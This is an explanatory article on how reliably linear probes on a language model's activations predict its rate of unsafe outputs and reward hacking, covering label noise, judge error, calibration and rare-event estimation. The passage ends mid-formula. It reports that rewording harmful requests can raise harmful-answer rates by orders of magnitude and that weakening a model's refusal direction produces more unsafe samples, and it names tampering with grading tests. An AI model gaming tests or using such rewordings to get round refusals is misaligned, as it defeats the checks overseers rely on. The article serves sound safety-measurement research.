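# How reliably linear probes on frozen activations predict a language model's propensity for unsafe outputs

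## What it means for a probe to predict a propensity

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a label or a number from the internal activations of a neural network, while the network stays unchanged. AI safety researchers use probes to estimate how likely a large language model is to produce an unsafe output in a given situation, for example by complying with a dangerous request or tampering with the tests that grade its code. They can also estimate this directly by sampling many responses and scoring each one, but the model then has to generate every response in full. A probe uses activations that the model already computes while processing the prompt, so it adds very little computation and can give an estimate before the model starts to respond.

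The reliability of a probe's estimate depends first on what its training labels recorded. A probe trained to detect harmful requests and a probe trained to predict harmful answers take the same input and have the same form, and they will give similar scores on many test sets. Their scores differ when the model refuses a harmful request, as most current chat models do in the large majority of cases.

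### From prompt to activations to sampled text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector that is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the vector after layer ℓ is

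h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

These vectors are the model's activations, and specialists call the running sum the residual stream. The model produces one vector for each token at each layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 4,000 vectors in a model with 40 layers.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it draws less probable tokens more often.

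A model's activations for a given prompt are identical on every run, apart from tiny numerical differences. Its responses may differ, but only because they are sampled at random. A probe placed at the end of the prompt therefore returns the same score every time and cannot predict which response will be sampled. At best, it can estimate the probability that the response will be unsafe.

Freezing the backbone means leaving the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how its layers process text, unchanged while fitting a probe to the activations. The probe then describes the model as it is, and none of its accuracy can come from further training of the model. But freezing can also reduce accuracy. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to predict, from a single attempt at a problem, how often a reasoning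 model would give the same answer again, with labels from ten runs per problem. Each forecaster began as a copy of the model. Retraining the whole copy worked better than training only the small prediction network on top, so a behaviour may be predictable even when a probe on a frozen backbone predicts it poorly.

### Fitting a linear probe

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the name "probes" to linear classifiers that they attached to the layers of image-recognition networks, and compared them to thermometers placed at many locations at once.

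A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b,

where h is an activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number in h by its counterpart in w and add up the products. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

For yes-or-no labels the usual method is logistic regression. It passes the score through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and finds the w and b under which the observed labels are most probable. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses this form to assign a probability that an AI agent's sequence of actions is unsafe. For numerical targets, such as a rate, researchers often use ridge regression, which minimises

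Σᵢ (w·hᵢ + b − vᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where vᵢ is the measured value for prompt i. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with several thousand weights and only a thousand labelled prompts could match its training labels exactly and still fail on every new prompt. Logistic probes usually carry the same penalty. Both fitting problems are convex, meaning that they have no local minima to get stuck in, so two teams with the same data and the same λ will end up with the same probe.

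Researchers still have to choose where in the model to take h, and the choice matters a good deal. In the image network ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio found that probes misclassified 99% of validation images at the input and 31% after the last of sixteen blocks. A linear probe measures only the information that a weighted sum can pick up. The later layers hold information about the image in that form, even though they cannot contain more of it than the input did.

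Token position has a similar effect in language models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares how well ten probes predict whether a model will emit a particular marker in its output. The best position was just before the model began reasoning, where the strongest probe reached a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks (0.5 is chance). Deep in the reasoning, scores on two benchmarks fell close to chance, but on another, some probes did better there than at the start.

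With dozens of layers and several token positions to try, some combination will look good by luck. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted whether models would solve mathematics and coding problems. They chose the layer, token position and penalty strength by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training data and checking on the remaining fifth, then repeating until each fifth had been used for checking. The protocol in *Agent Safety From Within* makes the same selection inside the training pool and scores the test set once.

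### Four targets that are easy to confuse

**The probe's target can be a property of the prompt**, such as whether it contains a harmful request. The label is then the same whichever model processes the prompt, and the probe is a concept probe. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) detect harmful requests, but on an independent set of prompts they also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Even a concept probe without such errors would not show how the model will respond. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. Adding a "harmfulness" direction to the activations can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding a "refusal" direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's internal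 classification of the request as harmful or harmless.

A probe can also be trained on the outcome of one sampled response, with each label recording whether the model's answer was correct or wrong, safe or unsafe. These labels are easy to collect. But if a model complies with a request 30% of the time, a single sample has a 70% chance of labelling that request "safe", which puts a 0 in the probe's training data where the true compliance rate is 0.3.

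Propensity can mean the expected score over many responses to the same prompt, in which case the label is an average over repeated samples. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured the share of sampled answers that were correct on competition mathematics problems, and compared it with how hard human students had found the same problems. Linear probes predicted human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success rates with only 0.40 to 0.64. Part of the gap may come from noisy labels, since GPT-OSS-20B's success rates were based on just five samples per problem. However, the Qwen models' rates were based on fifty, and the correlation still reached only 0.64. At least in mathematics, the properties of a prompt seem easier to decode than how the model will respond to it.

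Some probes predict a model's preference between options. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, showed models two tasks at a time and recorded which one they completed. They fitted a number to each task, called its utility, so that the utilities best accounted for these choices. They then trained a ridge probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of its prompt. On held-out tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. A utility doesn't measure how often a model completes a task, since a model might always pick a mathematics problem over a short story and still complete either one whenever it is the only task on offer. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, instead tried to decode human preferences,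 and a linear probe identified which of two replies a person had liked better in about 61% of held-out pairs.

### Propensity as a value function

The expected score is the target that matters for the question of unsafe outputs, and it has a simple definition. Let x be everything the model has received so far, including any system prompt. Let y be a response sampled from the model, and let s(x, y) be the score that a judge gives to that response. The propensity is

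V(x) = E[s(x, y)], with y sampled from the model given x.

E stands for the average over all the responses the model might give, each weighted by its probability. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. If it returns 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, V(x) is the probability of an unsafe response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead uses a judge that rates from 1 to 5 how much a response helps someone with a harmful aim. An average grade of 3 could then mean that the model always gives partial help, or that it refuses half the time and helps fully the other half. These risks differ but have the same V(x), which is a reason to prefer a yes-or-no judge when measuring the probability of serious harm.

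Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has long used the same expression under another name. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, write the value function of a language model as

V(x) = E[R(x, y)],

where R is the reward for response y, in their case 1 for a verified correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their training method needs this number as a baseline, to tell whether a particular response did better or worse than the model usually does on that prompt, and they estimate it with a linear probe on the model's own activations. Put the judge's score s in place of the reward R and their value function becomes the propensity defined above. Throughout, a "reward-like" quantity means V(x) in this sense: the average score of the model's own outputs, whether the score marks correctness, harmfulness, compliance or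 cheating.

Because of the identity, evidence about reward probes is also relevant to safety probes, but only partly. A program can check a mathematics answer exactly, whereas judges of harm disagree, and unsafe responses are usually much rarer than wrong answers.

Even when a probe has access to a response, predicting the expected score differs from predicting that response's outcome. For example, Choi and colleagues give their probe activations from one sampled attempt at a problem, but train it to predict the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt. They exclude the attempt that supplies the activations because the probe could otherwise improve its predictions by detecting whether that attempt had succeeded.

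V(x) depends on both the model and the prompt. Retraining the model or raising the temperature may change V(x), but it doesn't change the prompt or how harmful the request is. Other papers use "propensity" more broadly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) covers traits such as introversion and risk aversion, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) quotes its definition of the term, "systematic tendencies in model behavior". Those traits describe a model across many tasks, whereas V(x) is a number for one context.

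### A worked example with three prompts

Suppose a model receives three requests: one for pipe bomb instructions, which it always refuses; one for a phishing email in a bank's name, which it writes 30% of the time; and one for a banana bread recipe. The judge returns 1 if the response gives harmful help and 0 otherwise.

| Prompt | Harmful request? | Propensity V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe bomb instructions | Yes | 0 |
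| Phishing email | Yes | 0.3 |
| Banana bread recipe | No | 0 |

A perfect concept probe gives the bomb request and the phishing request the same high score, but a perfect propensity probe gives the bomb request the lowest score, the same as the recipe's.

Real models behave in much this way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open-weight models 876 harmful prompts and sampled 20 responses to each prompt at varying temperatures. Most prompts got the same verdict every time, usually a refusal, but 18% to 28%, depending on the model, were unstable, meaning their verdicts varied. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. The unstable prompts clustered by topic. In the model Larsen studied most closely, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. On data like these, a probe that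 only detected copyright requests would appear to predict propensity fairly well.

The usual measure of a probe's accuracy can hide such a mix-up. AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Let the model answer each of the three prompts 100 times. That gives 30 unsafe responses, all to the phishing request, and 270 safe ones. The concept probe scores each unsafe case above the 100 recipe cases and ties it with the 170 safe responses to harmful requests, so its AUROC is (100 + 85)/270, or 0.69. The propensity probe scores each unsafe case above 200 safe ones and ties it with the 70 occasions on which the model declined to write the phishing email, which makes (200 + 35)/270, or 0.87. Changing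 the number of benign prompts changes both figures:

| Test prompts | Perfect concept probe | Perfect propensity probe |
|---|---|---|
| The two harmful requests only | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| With one benign request | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| With ten benign requests | 0.93 | 0.97 |

With enough harmless prompts in the test set, a probe that detects only the topic of the request gets an AUROC above 0.9. Its reliance on topic shows only in the row with harmful requests alone. The propensity probe's AUROC stays below 1 in every row because the probe gives the phishing request the same score whatever output is sampled. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that predicted 0.9 where the true rate was 0.3 could have the same AUROC as an exact one. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, must therefore be checked separately.

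Reliability involves three questions. The first is whether the probe predicts V(x) on held-out prompts of the kind it was trained on, and does so better than a prediction from the prompt's wording alone. The second is whether it transfers to new topics, to situations where nobody asked for anything harmful, and to later versions of the model. A probe may transfer well enough for one use but not another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, concept probes trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on two of its successors, but a decision threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. The third question, which Belinkov raises about probing in general, is whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. It must do so if someone wants to change its behaviour by acting on the probe's direction, but a monitor that only has to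 raise an alarm can work either way.

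## Measuring the rate a probe is meant to predict

Researchers can't observe a propensity directly, so they estimate it by sampling the model's outputs and having a judge label them. They train the probe on these estimates and test it against more estimates of the same kind. Noise in the test labels can therefore make a perfect probe look mediocre, and a probe that has learned the judge's mistakes can look more accurate than it is.

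### From sampled responses to a label

To label one prompt, a researcher fixes the model, the system prompt and the sampling settings, draws K responses, has a judge score each one, and takes the average:

p̂ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K.

With a yes-or-no judge, p̂ estimates the true rate p, which is V(x). K, the number of responses sampled per prompt, varies widely between studies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* drew 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0 to each of 313 harmful requests. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) drew five responses at temperature 0.7 for each of 3,000 mathematics problems in ten languages.

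If the samples are independent, p̂ has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). For a true rate of 0.3, that is about 0.20 with five samples and 0.05 with a hundred. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose K = 100 in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* after finding that further samples added little. At a true rate of 0.5, where the standard error is largest, a hundred samples give a 95% interval of about ten percentage points either way. Narrowing that to five points either way would take nearly 400 samples.

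A prompt's label depends on the sampling temperature. Larsen found that repeated runs of a prompt disagreed more at higher temperatures, with an average flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. When Yang and colleagues varied the temperature on three question sets, average success rates moved by little more than one percentage point, but individual prompts were less stable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's per-prompt success rates at temperatures 0.7 and 0.175 had a rank correlation of only 0.81. A probe fitted to labels from one temperature may therefore rank prompts somewhat wrongly at another.

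Researchers must also keep close variants of a prompt together when they split the data into training and test sets. Paganelli and colleagues put all ten translations of each problem in the same set. Otherwise, a probe could score well on the test set by recognising problems it had been trained on in another language.

### What a single response or a cut-off leaves out

Many datasets have one response per prompt. Larsen found that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommended at least three samples per prompt for a benchmark and ten or more for a decision about deployment. Ten samples may be enough to tell whether a model mostly refuses a request, but a rate of 30% would still have a standard error of 14 percentage points.

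Single outcomes can nevertheless be good enough for training. Let c be 1 if a sampled response is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let r be the probe's prediction. Averaged over the responses that the model might give, the squared error is

E[(r − c)²] = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

If a model responds unsafely to a prompt at a true rate p, a prediction r scored against one sampled response has an expected squared error of (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for whole datasets. The last term does not depend on r, so the error is smallest when r equals the true rate. With enough training prompts, the randomness in individual responses averages out. On a test set, however, p(1 − p) remains in the score, and one response per prompt is not enough to tell how much of a probe's error comes from it.

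A single outcome is also a poor substitute for the rate when users can try again. If a model complies with a request 3% of the time, someone who repeats it 16 times has a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Yang and colleagues tested a similar case in mathematics by predicting whether Qwen3-8B would solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Treating one observed outcome as the success rate gave a mean squared error of 0.125, compared with 0.027 for a linear probe trained on success rates.

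Thresholding the rate at 0.5 is worse than using single outcomes, because adding prompts cannot correct the error it introduces. Suppose the rates across a set of prompts follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, which has a mean of 0.1, with most rates close to zero and a long tail of higher ones. Only 1.5% of the prompts have a rate above 0.5, and they produce about 9% of the unsafe responses. The threshold would label all the other prompts "safe", although they produce the remaining 91%.

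Applying a threshold to the judge's score for each response is different, because averaging the resulting zeros and ones still gives a rate. *Estimating Tail Risks* converts its judge's five grades to a scale from 0 to 1 and counts a response as harmful if it scores at least 0.75, so a partially helpful response that scores 0.5 counts as safe. A lower threshold would give a higher rate for the same model and prompt, so the threshold needs to be reported with the propensity.

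### How the judge's mistakes enter the label

Let q₁ be the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of safe responses that it passes (its specificity). With many samples, the measured rate approaches

measured rate = q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p).

A judge with q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.98 would measure a true rate of 10% as 10.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. It would measure a true rate of 0.1% as 2.1%, which is 21 times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also concludes that false positives dominate the error in content moderation when violations are rare.

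If q₁ and q₀ are known, solving the equation for p removes the bias:

p = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, together with a confidence interval, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates q₁ and q₀ from a separate set of responses whose correct labels are known. The correction works badly with a weak judge because its variance grows as 1/J², where J is the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1 (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). The same paper warns that applying a judge's error rates measured on one model's responses to another model's responses can introduce new bias.

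If the judge's error rates are the same on every prompt, the measured rate is a linear function of the true rate, so the prompts keep their order and only the scale is wrong. But a judge might flag many harmless answers about medication and hardly any about computer security. The labels for medical prompts would then be too high, and a probe could raise its measured accuracy by learning to recognise medical topics. A larger K would not help, because the judge would repeat the mistake on every sample.

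### The noise ceiling

Even with a perfect judge, sampling noise limits the correlation that any predictor can reach. Write the label as p̂ = p + e, where e is the sampling error. For a prompt with rate p, the error averages zero and has variance p(1 − p)/K. Across all prompts, the variance of the labels is therefore

Var(p̂) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K.

A perfect predictor outputs p. Since e averages zero at every value of p, the covariance between p and p̂ is just Var(p). Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

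ceiling = √( Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K) ).

For the Beta(0.5, 4.5) rates, Var(p) = 0.015 and E[p(1 − p)] = 0.075.

| Samples per prompt (K) | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

A probe with a correlation of 0.40 is thus almost perfect if each test label comes from a single response, but poor if each comes from fifty, so comparing probes across papers by raw correlation can be badly misleading.

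The ceiling also depends on which prompts are in the test set. If the mean rate stays at 0.1 but Var(p) falls to 0.005 because the prompts are more alike, the ceiling for K = 10 drops from 0.82 to 0.61. Restricting a test to harmful requests on one topic may therefore lower a probe's correlation even if its predictions are as good as before.

Neuroscientists use the same formula to judge how well a model could possibly predict noisy brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to estimate the ceiling when the true signal is unknown. One method, which applies directly to propensity labels, splits each prompt's samples into two random halves, averages each half, and computes the correlation r between the two sets of averages. The estimated ceiling is √(2r/(1 + r)). In the example with K = 10, the halves of five samples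 correlate at 0.5, which gives 0.82 as before.

Maier and colleagues found that existing methods underestimate the ceiling in various settings, such as when the underlying signal changes between recordings. This matters less for language models, because a researcher can repeat a prompt under identical conditions. But a judge's consistent mistakes appear in both halves of the data and raise the correlation between them, so the estimated ceiling can be high even when the labels are wrong.

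### Calibration: whether a predicted 10% means 10%

Halving every prediction changes neither the AUROC nor the correlation, but it halves the number of unsafe responses an operator would expect. To check whether predictions match observed rates, researchers group the predictions into bins, for example 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plot the observed rate in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated probe's plot, called a reliability curve, lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of cases.

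Paganelli and colleagues found that probes can rank problems well in a new language but misestimate the success rates. They trained linear probes on English prompts to predict how often Qwen3-4B would solve a problem, then tested them in nine other languages. The average AUROC was 0.729, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each test language, but the calibration error was four times as high, at 0.125 against 0.031. The model solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili, and the same score from the English probe corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Rescaling the scores with a single curve for all languages reduced the error only to 0.099. Training on all ten languages, with the same total number of prompts, reduced it to 0.043. A decision threshold can fail for the same reason, and further training of the model can also make it fail.

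Probes for safety-related concepts have similar problems. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) mostly gave lower probabilities than GPT-4o's judgments warranted, by an amount that varied between datasets. More complex probes may not help. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with 600 training examples per domain, linear probes were better calibrated than small neural networks in every domain, apparently because the networks overfitted.

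A probe that predicts the average rate for every prompt can be perfectly calibrated, so a low calibration error does not make a probe useful. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, penalises both poor calibration and a failure to tell prompts apart, but it has to be compared with a baseline. With the Beta(0.5, 4.5) rates and single outcomes as labels, a constant prediction of 0.1 scores 0.09 and a perfect predictor scores 0.075. Any useful probe scores between the two. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) uses a small neural network to predict success rates and reports Brier scores from 0.157 for a small model to 0.121 for a larger one. If a model succeeded 85% of the time, a constant prediction of 0.85 would score 0.128, so these scores mean little without the average success rate.

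The same caution applies to scores against repeated samples. On GSM8K, the linear probe that Yang and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.038, only slightly better than the roughly 0.041 that their figures imply for predicting the model's average success rate on every problem. Random guesses scored 0.314. For gpt-oss-20b, the constant prediction would have done at least as well as the probe. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the Qwen3-8B probe improved much more on the constant, scoring 0.116 against about 0.19.

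### When unsafe responses are rare

If a prompt produces an unsafe response 1 time in 10,000, a hundred samples will contain none 99% of the time. Almost every label for such prompts is then zero, and the few positive labels are 0.01, a hundred times too high. Even with 10,000 samples per prompt, 37% of these prompts will show no unsafe response. Such rates still matter for a widely used model, because a million requests a day would produce about a hundred unsafe responses.

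*Estimating Tail Risks* measured how much harmful behavior a test misses if it collects only one response per request. For each model, it compared the share of the 313 harmful requests that got a harmful answer when the model always chose the most probable token with the share that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
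| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures are sensitive to the judge's errors. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer even from a model that never gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on this model's refusals. But estimating a very low rate requires a judge with an even lower false-positive rate.

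Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed. The idea is to sample from a second model, called the proposal, that gives unsafe responses more often, and then to correct for the difference:

p̂ = (1/K) Σᵢ [P_target(yᵢ | x) / P_proposal(yᵢ | x)] · s(x, yᵢ), with each yᵢ sampled from the proposal.

Suppose the target model gives an unsafe response once in 10,000 tries, and the proposal does so 20% of the time. If every unsafe response is 2,000 times as likely under the proposal, each one gets a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 samples from the proposal will be unsafe, so the estimate is (100/2,000)/500, which is 1 in 10,000.

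In practice the weights differ from response to response, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. The proposal should therefore stay as close to the target as possible while still producing enough unsafe responses. *Estimating Tail Risks* builds it from the target model itself by weakening the activation direction associated with refusal. The method can also blend the proposal's token probabilities with the target's, or switch to the target after the first few tokens. An automatic search on 10% of the requests chooses the settings. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

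Estimates can be checked against brute-force sampling only for requests where that sampling produces at least one unsafe response. Even ten unsafe responses in 10,000 are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of brute-force sampling could confirm. If the proposal rarely produces a kind of unsafe response that the target does give, the estimate will usually be too low.

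Because these estimates took less compute, the study could test how much wording matters. It used Grok-3 to rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When a request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million. It was 19% for the rewrite most likely to get one, which asked how such beliefs could be spread "most potently".

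Each label thus applies only to one exact wording, and a probe has to detect differences between prompts that mean nearly the same thing. The usual training loss barely penalizes a probe for missing these differences when rates are low. Predicting zero for a prompt with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a squared error of only one in a million. A probe for rare behaviour would need a target such as the logarithm of the rate, and *Estimating Tail Risks* also uses log ratios to measure the accuracy of its estimates.

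### Paying for the samples once

Resampling at every request would defeat the purpose of a probe, but a predictor can be trained on resampled labels and then reused without more resampling. Levy and colleagues trained one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. To forecast how often a model would repeat its answer, they ran each of 4,500 prompts ten times, with up to 8,000 tokens per run. Each run's label is the fraction of the other runs that gave the same answer, which is (c − 1)/(n − 1) if c of n runs gave it. Like Choi and colleagues' reward targets, the label excludes the run that the predictor reads.

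The forecaster needs a single pass through a run the model has already produced. Its predictions for Qwen3.5-2B had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the labels. Given the same runs, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had correlations of 0.27 and 0.22, and were estimated to use more than 10,000 times as much compute.

This forecaster is a retrained copy of the model with an added network that combines information from every position in the run, rather than a linear probe. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, freezing the copy lowered the rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.48. Even the frozen version is more flexible than a weighted sum of activations, so the result does not show how well a linear probe would do. Moreover, the forecaster predicts consistency, which differs from safety because a model can give the same harmful answer every time.

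One round of sampling also does not cover every later use. When a forecaster was trained on two of the three datasets, its rank correlation on the third was between 0.01 and 0.24. Training it further on labels from the third dataset raised the correlation to between 0.19 and 0.54, but getting those labels required another round of sampling.

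## Probes that predict reward and reward hacking

A linear probe can predict fairly accurately how often a model will solve a problem, at least when the probe is applied to one of the model's attempts as well as the problem. The best evidence comes from mathematics and coding, where a program checks each answer, so few are mislabeled. The evidence on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, is less direct.

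### Estimating expected reward from one attempt

Choi and colleagues use V(x) as the baseline in reinforcement learning. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. One common method, GRPO, estimates the baseline by sampling a group of responses to each prompt and averaging their rewards. Another, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, which is usually about as large as the model. Choi and colleagues' method, POISE, instead estimates the baseline with a ridge regression on activations that the training run already computes.

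The regression has three kinds of input. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, they are:

- the average activation over the last ten tokens of the prompt, at layer 19
- the average activation over the last ten tokens of the model's reasoning, at the same layer
- the average token entropy over the whole response, over the reasoning and over the final answer

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is close to zero when one token is nearly certain. The inputs total 5,123 numbers per example. POISE standardises them, fits the weights, and clips each prediction to the range from 0 to 1.

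Because the reasoning activations and the entropies come from a sampled response, POISE's task is easier than forecasting from the prompt alone.

A probe that reads a response also risks leakage, so its training label must leave out that response's reward. If the label were instead the average reward over all K responses to the prompt, it would partly reveal whether that response was correct. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the expected label with K = 8 would be 0.56 when the response is correct and 0.44 when it is wrong. With K = 2, the two values would be further apart, at 0.75 and 0.25.

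Choi and colleagues therefore use a leave-one-out target. For the example built from response i, the label is

V̂₋ᵢ(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ rⱼ, summed over every j except i.

Given the prompt, the other responses are independent of response i, so in the example above the label averages 0.5 whether or not response i is correct. Signs that response i succeeded can still help the probe, because a correct answer is evidence that the problem is easy, but they now help only as much as they help predict the other responses.

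The baseline in reinforcement learning must also be independent of the response it is compared with, or it biases the training updates. POISE therefore samples two responses to each prompt and uses the inputs from each one to predict the baseline for the other. When Choi and colleagues instead predicted each baseline from the response's own inputs, Qwen3-4B averaged 40.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks after training, compared with 50.1% for the full method.

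### How accurate the probe is on a fixed model

Before using the probe in training, Choi and colleagues tested it on four frozen models, the largest of which was GPT-OSS-120B. They used five datasets covering mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. For each of the 20 pairs of model and dataset, they fitted a probe to 4,096 examples and compared its predictions on held-out prompts with the average reward of eight responses to each prompt. The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.87.

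They also trained a critic for each combination, starting from a copy of the model and adjusting all its weights (or, for GPT-OSS-120B, a small set of added weights). The probe had a lower mean error than the critic in 16 of the 20 cases and a higher correlation in 18. However, the critic saw only the prompt, while the probe also had a sampled response. A separate test on Qwen3-4B shows how much this matters:

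| Input to the probe | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Response length only | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| Prompt activations only | 0.569 | 0.234 |
| Token entropy only | 0.780 | 0.152 |
| Reasoning activations only | 0.821 | 0.132 |
| Prompt, reasoning and entropy together | 0.834 | 0.124 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the response, since three entropy averages predict the success rate far better than 2,560 activations from the end of the prompt. The critic, which sees only the prompt, had a correlation of 0.676 and a mean error of 0.262 in its own test on the same collection of mathematics problems. A probe limited to the prompt would have a worse correlation than the critic but a slightly better mean error. POISE's lead over the critic therefore does not show that a frozen model's activations predict better than a retrained network given the same information.

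Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the test labels. For a problem with a true success rate of 0.5, even a perfect prediction would differ from the success rate measured over eight responses by about 0.14 on average. The gap is smaller for problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. A mean error of 0.124 may therefore be close to the best possible, depending on how many problems have success rates near 0.5.

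A linear probe seems to be enough for this task. Choi and colleagues gave the same inputs to seven neural networks with one to nine hidden layers. The networks' correlations ranged from 0.754 to 0.814, all below the linear probe's 0.834, though two networks had slightly lower mean errors than the probe, at 0.123 and 0.117. The networks might benefit more from extra training data, but these results show little sign of a strong signal that a linear probe misses.

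The choice of layer made little difference either. Across the 18 layers tested, the correlation ranged from 0.807 at layer 1 to 0.834. Every version also received the entropies, which are computed from the model's final output and reach 0.780 alone, so these results don't show that the first layers represent the chance of success well.

These results are for fixed models. In the full method, the model changes at every training step, and POISE refits the probe each time on a buffer of recent responses. It keeps separate probes for mathematics, code and the other subjects. In checks every 40 steps, the refitted probes' accuracy stayed about the same while the model improved. A probe that was not refitted might have become less accurate.

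The probe's estimates were good enough to be useful in training. After training on six subjects, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% across 17 benchmarks with POISE and 56.8% with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. It averaged 56.4% with RLOO, which also samples two responses but uses the reward of one directly as the baseline for the other. The probe's prediction from a response was therefore a better baseline than that response's verified reward.

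### Tracking value as a response unfolds

A value function can also apply to a partly written response. After each token, the prompt and the text so far form a state. The value of this state is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer, so a sound step should raise it and a mistake should lower it.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to estimate the value at every token. It is a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, so it is not linear. They used temporal-difference learning, which compares each estimate with the next one. If V(s_t) is the estimate after token t, the errors are

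δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_(t−1)) during the response, and

δ = r − V(s_T) at the end,

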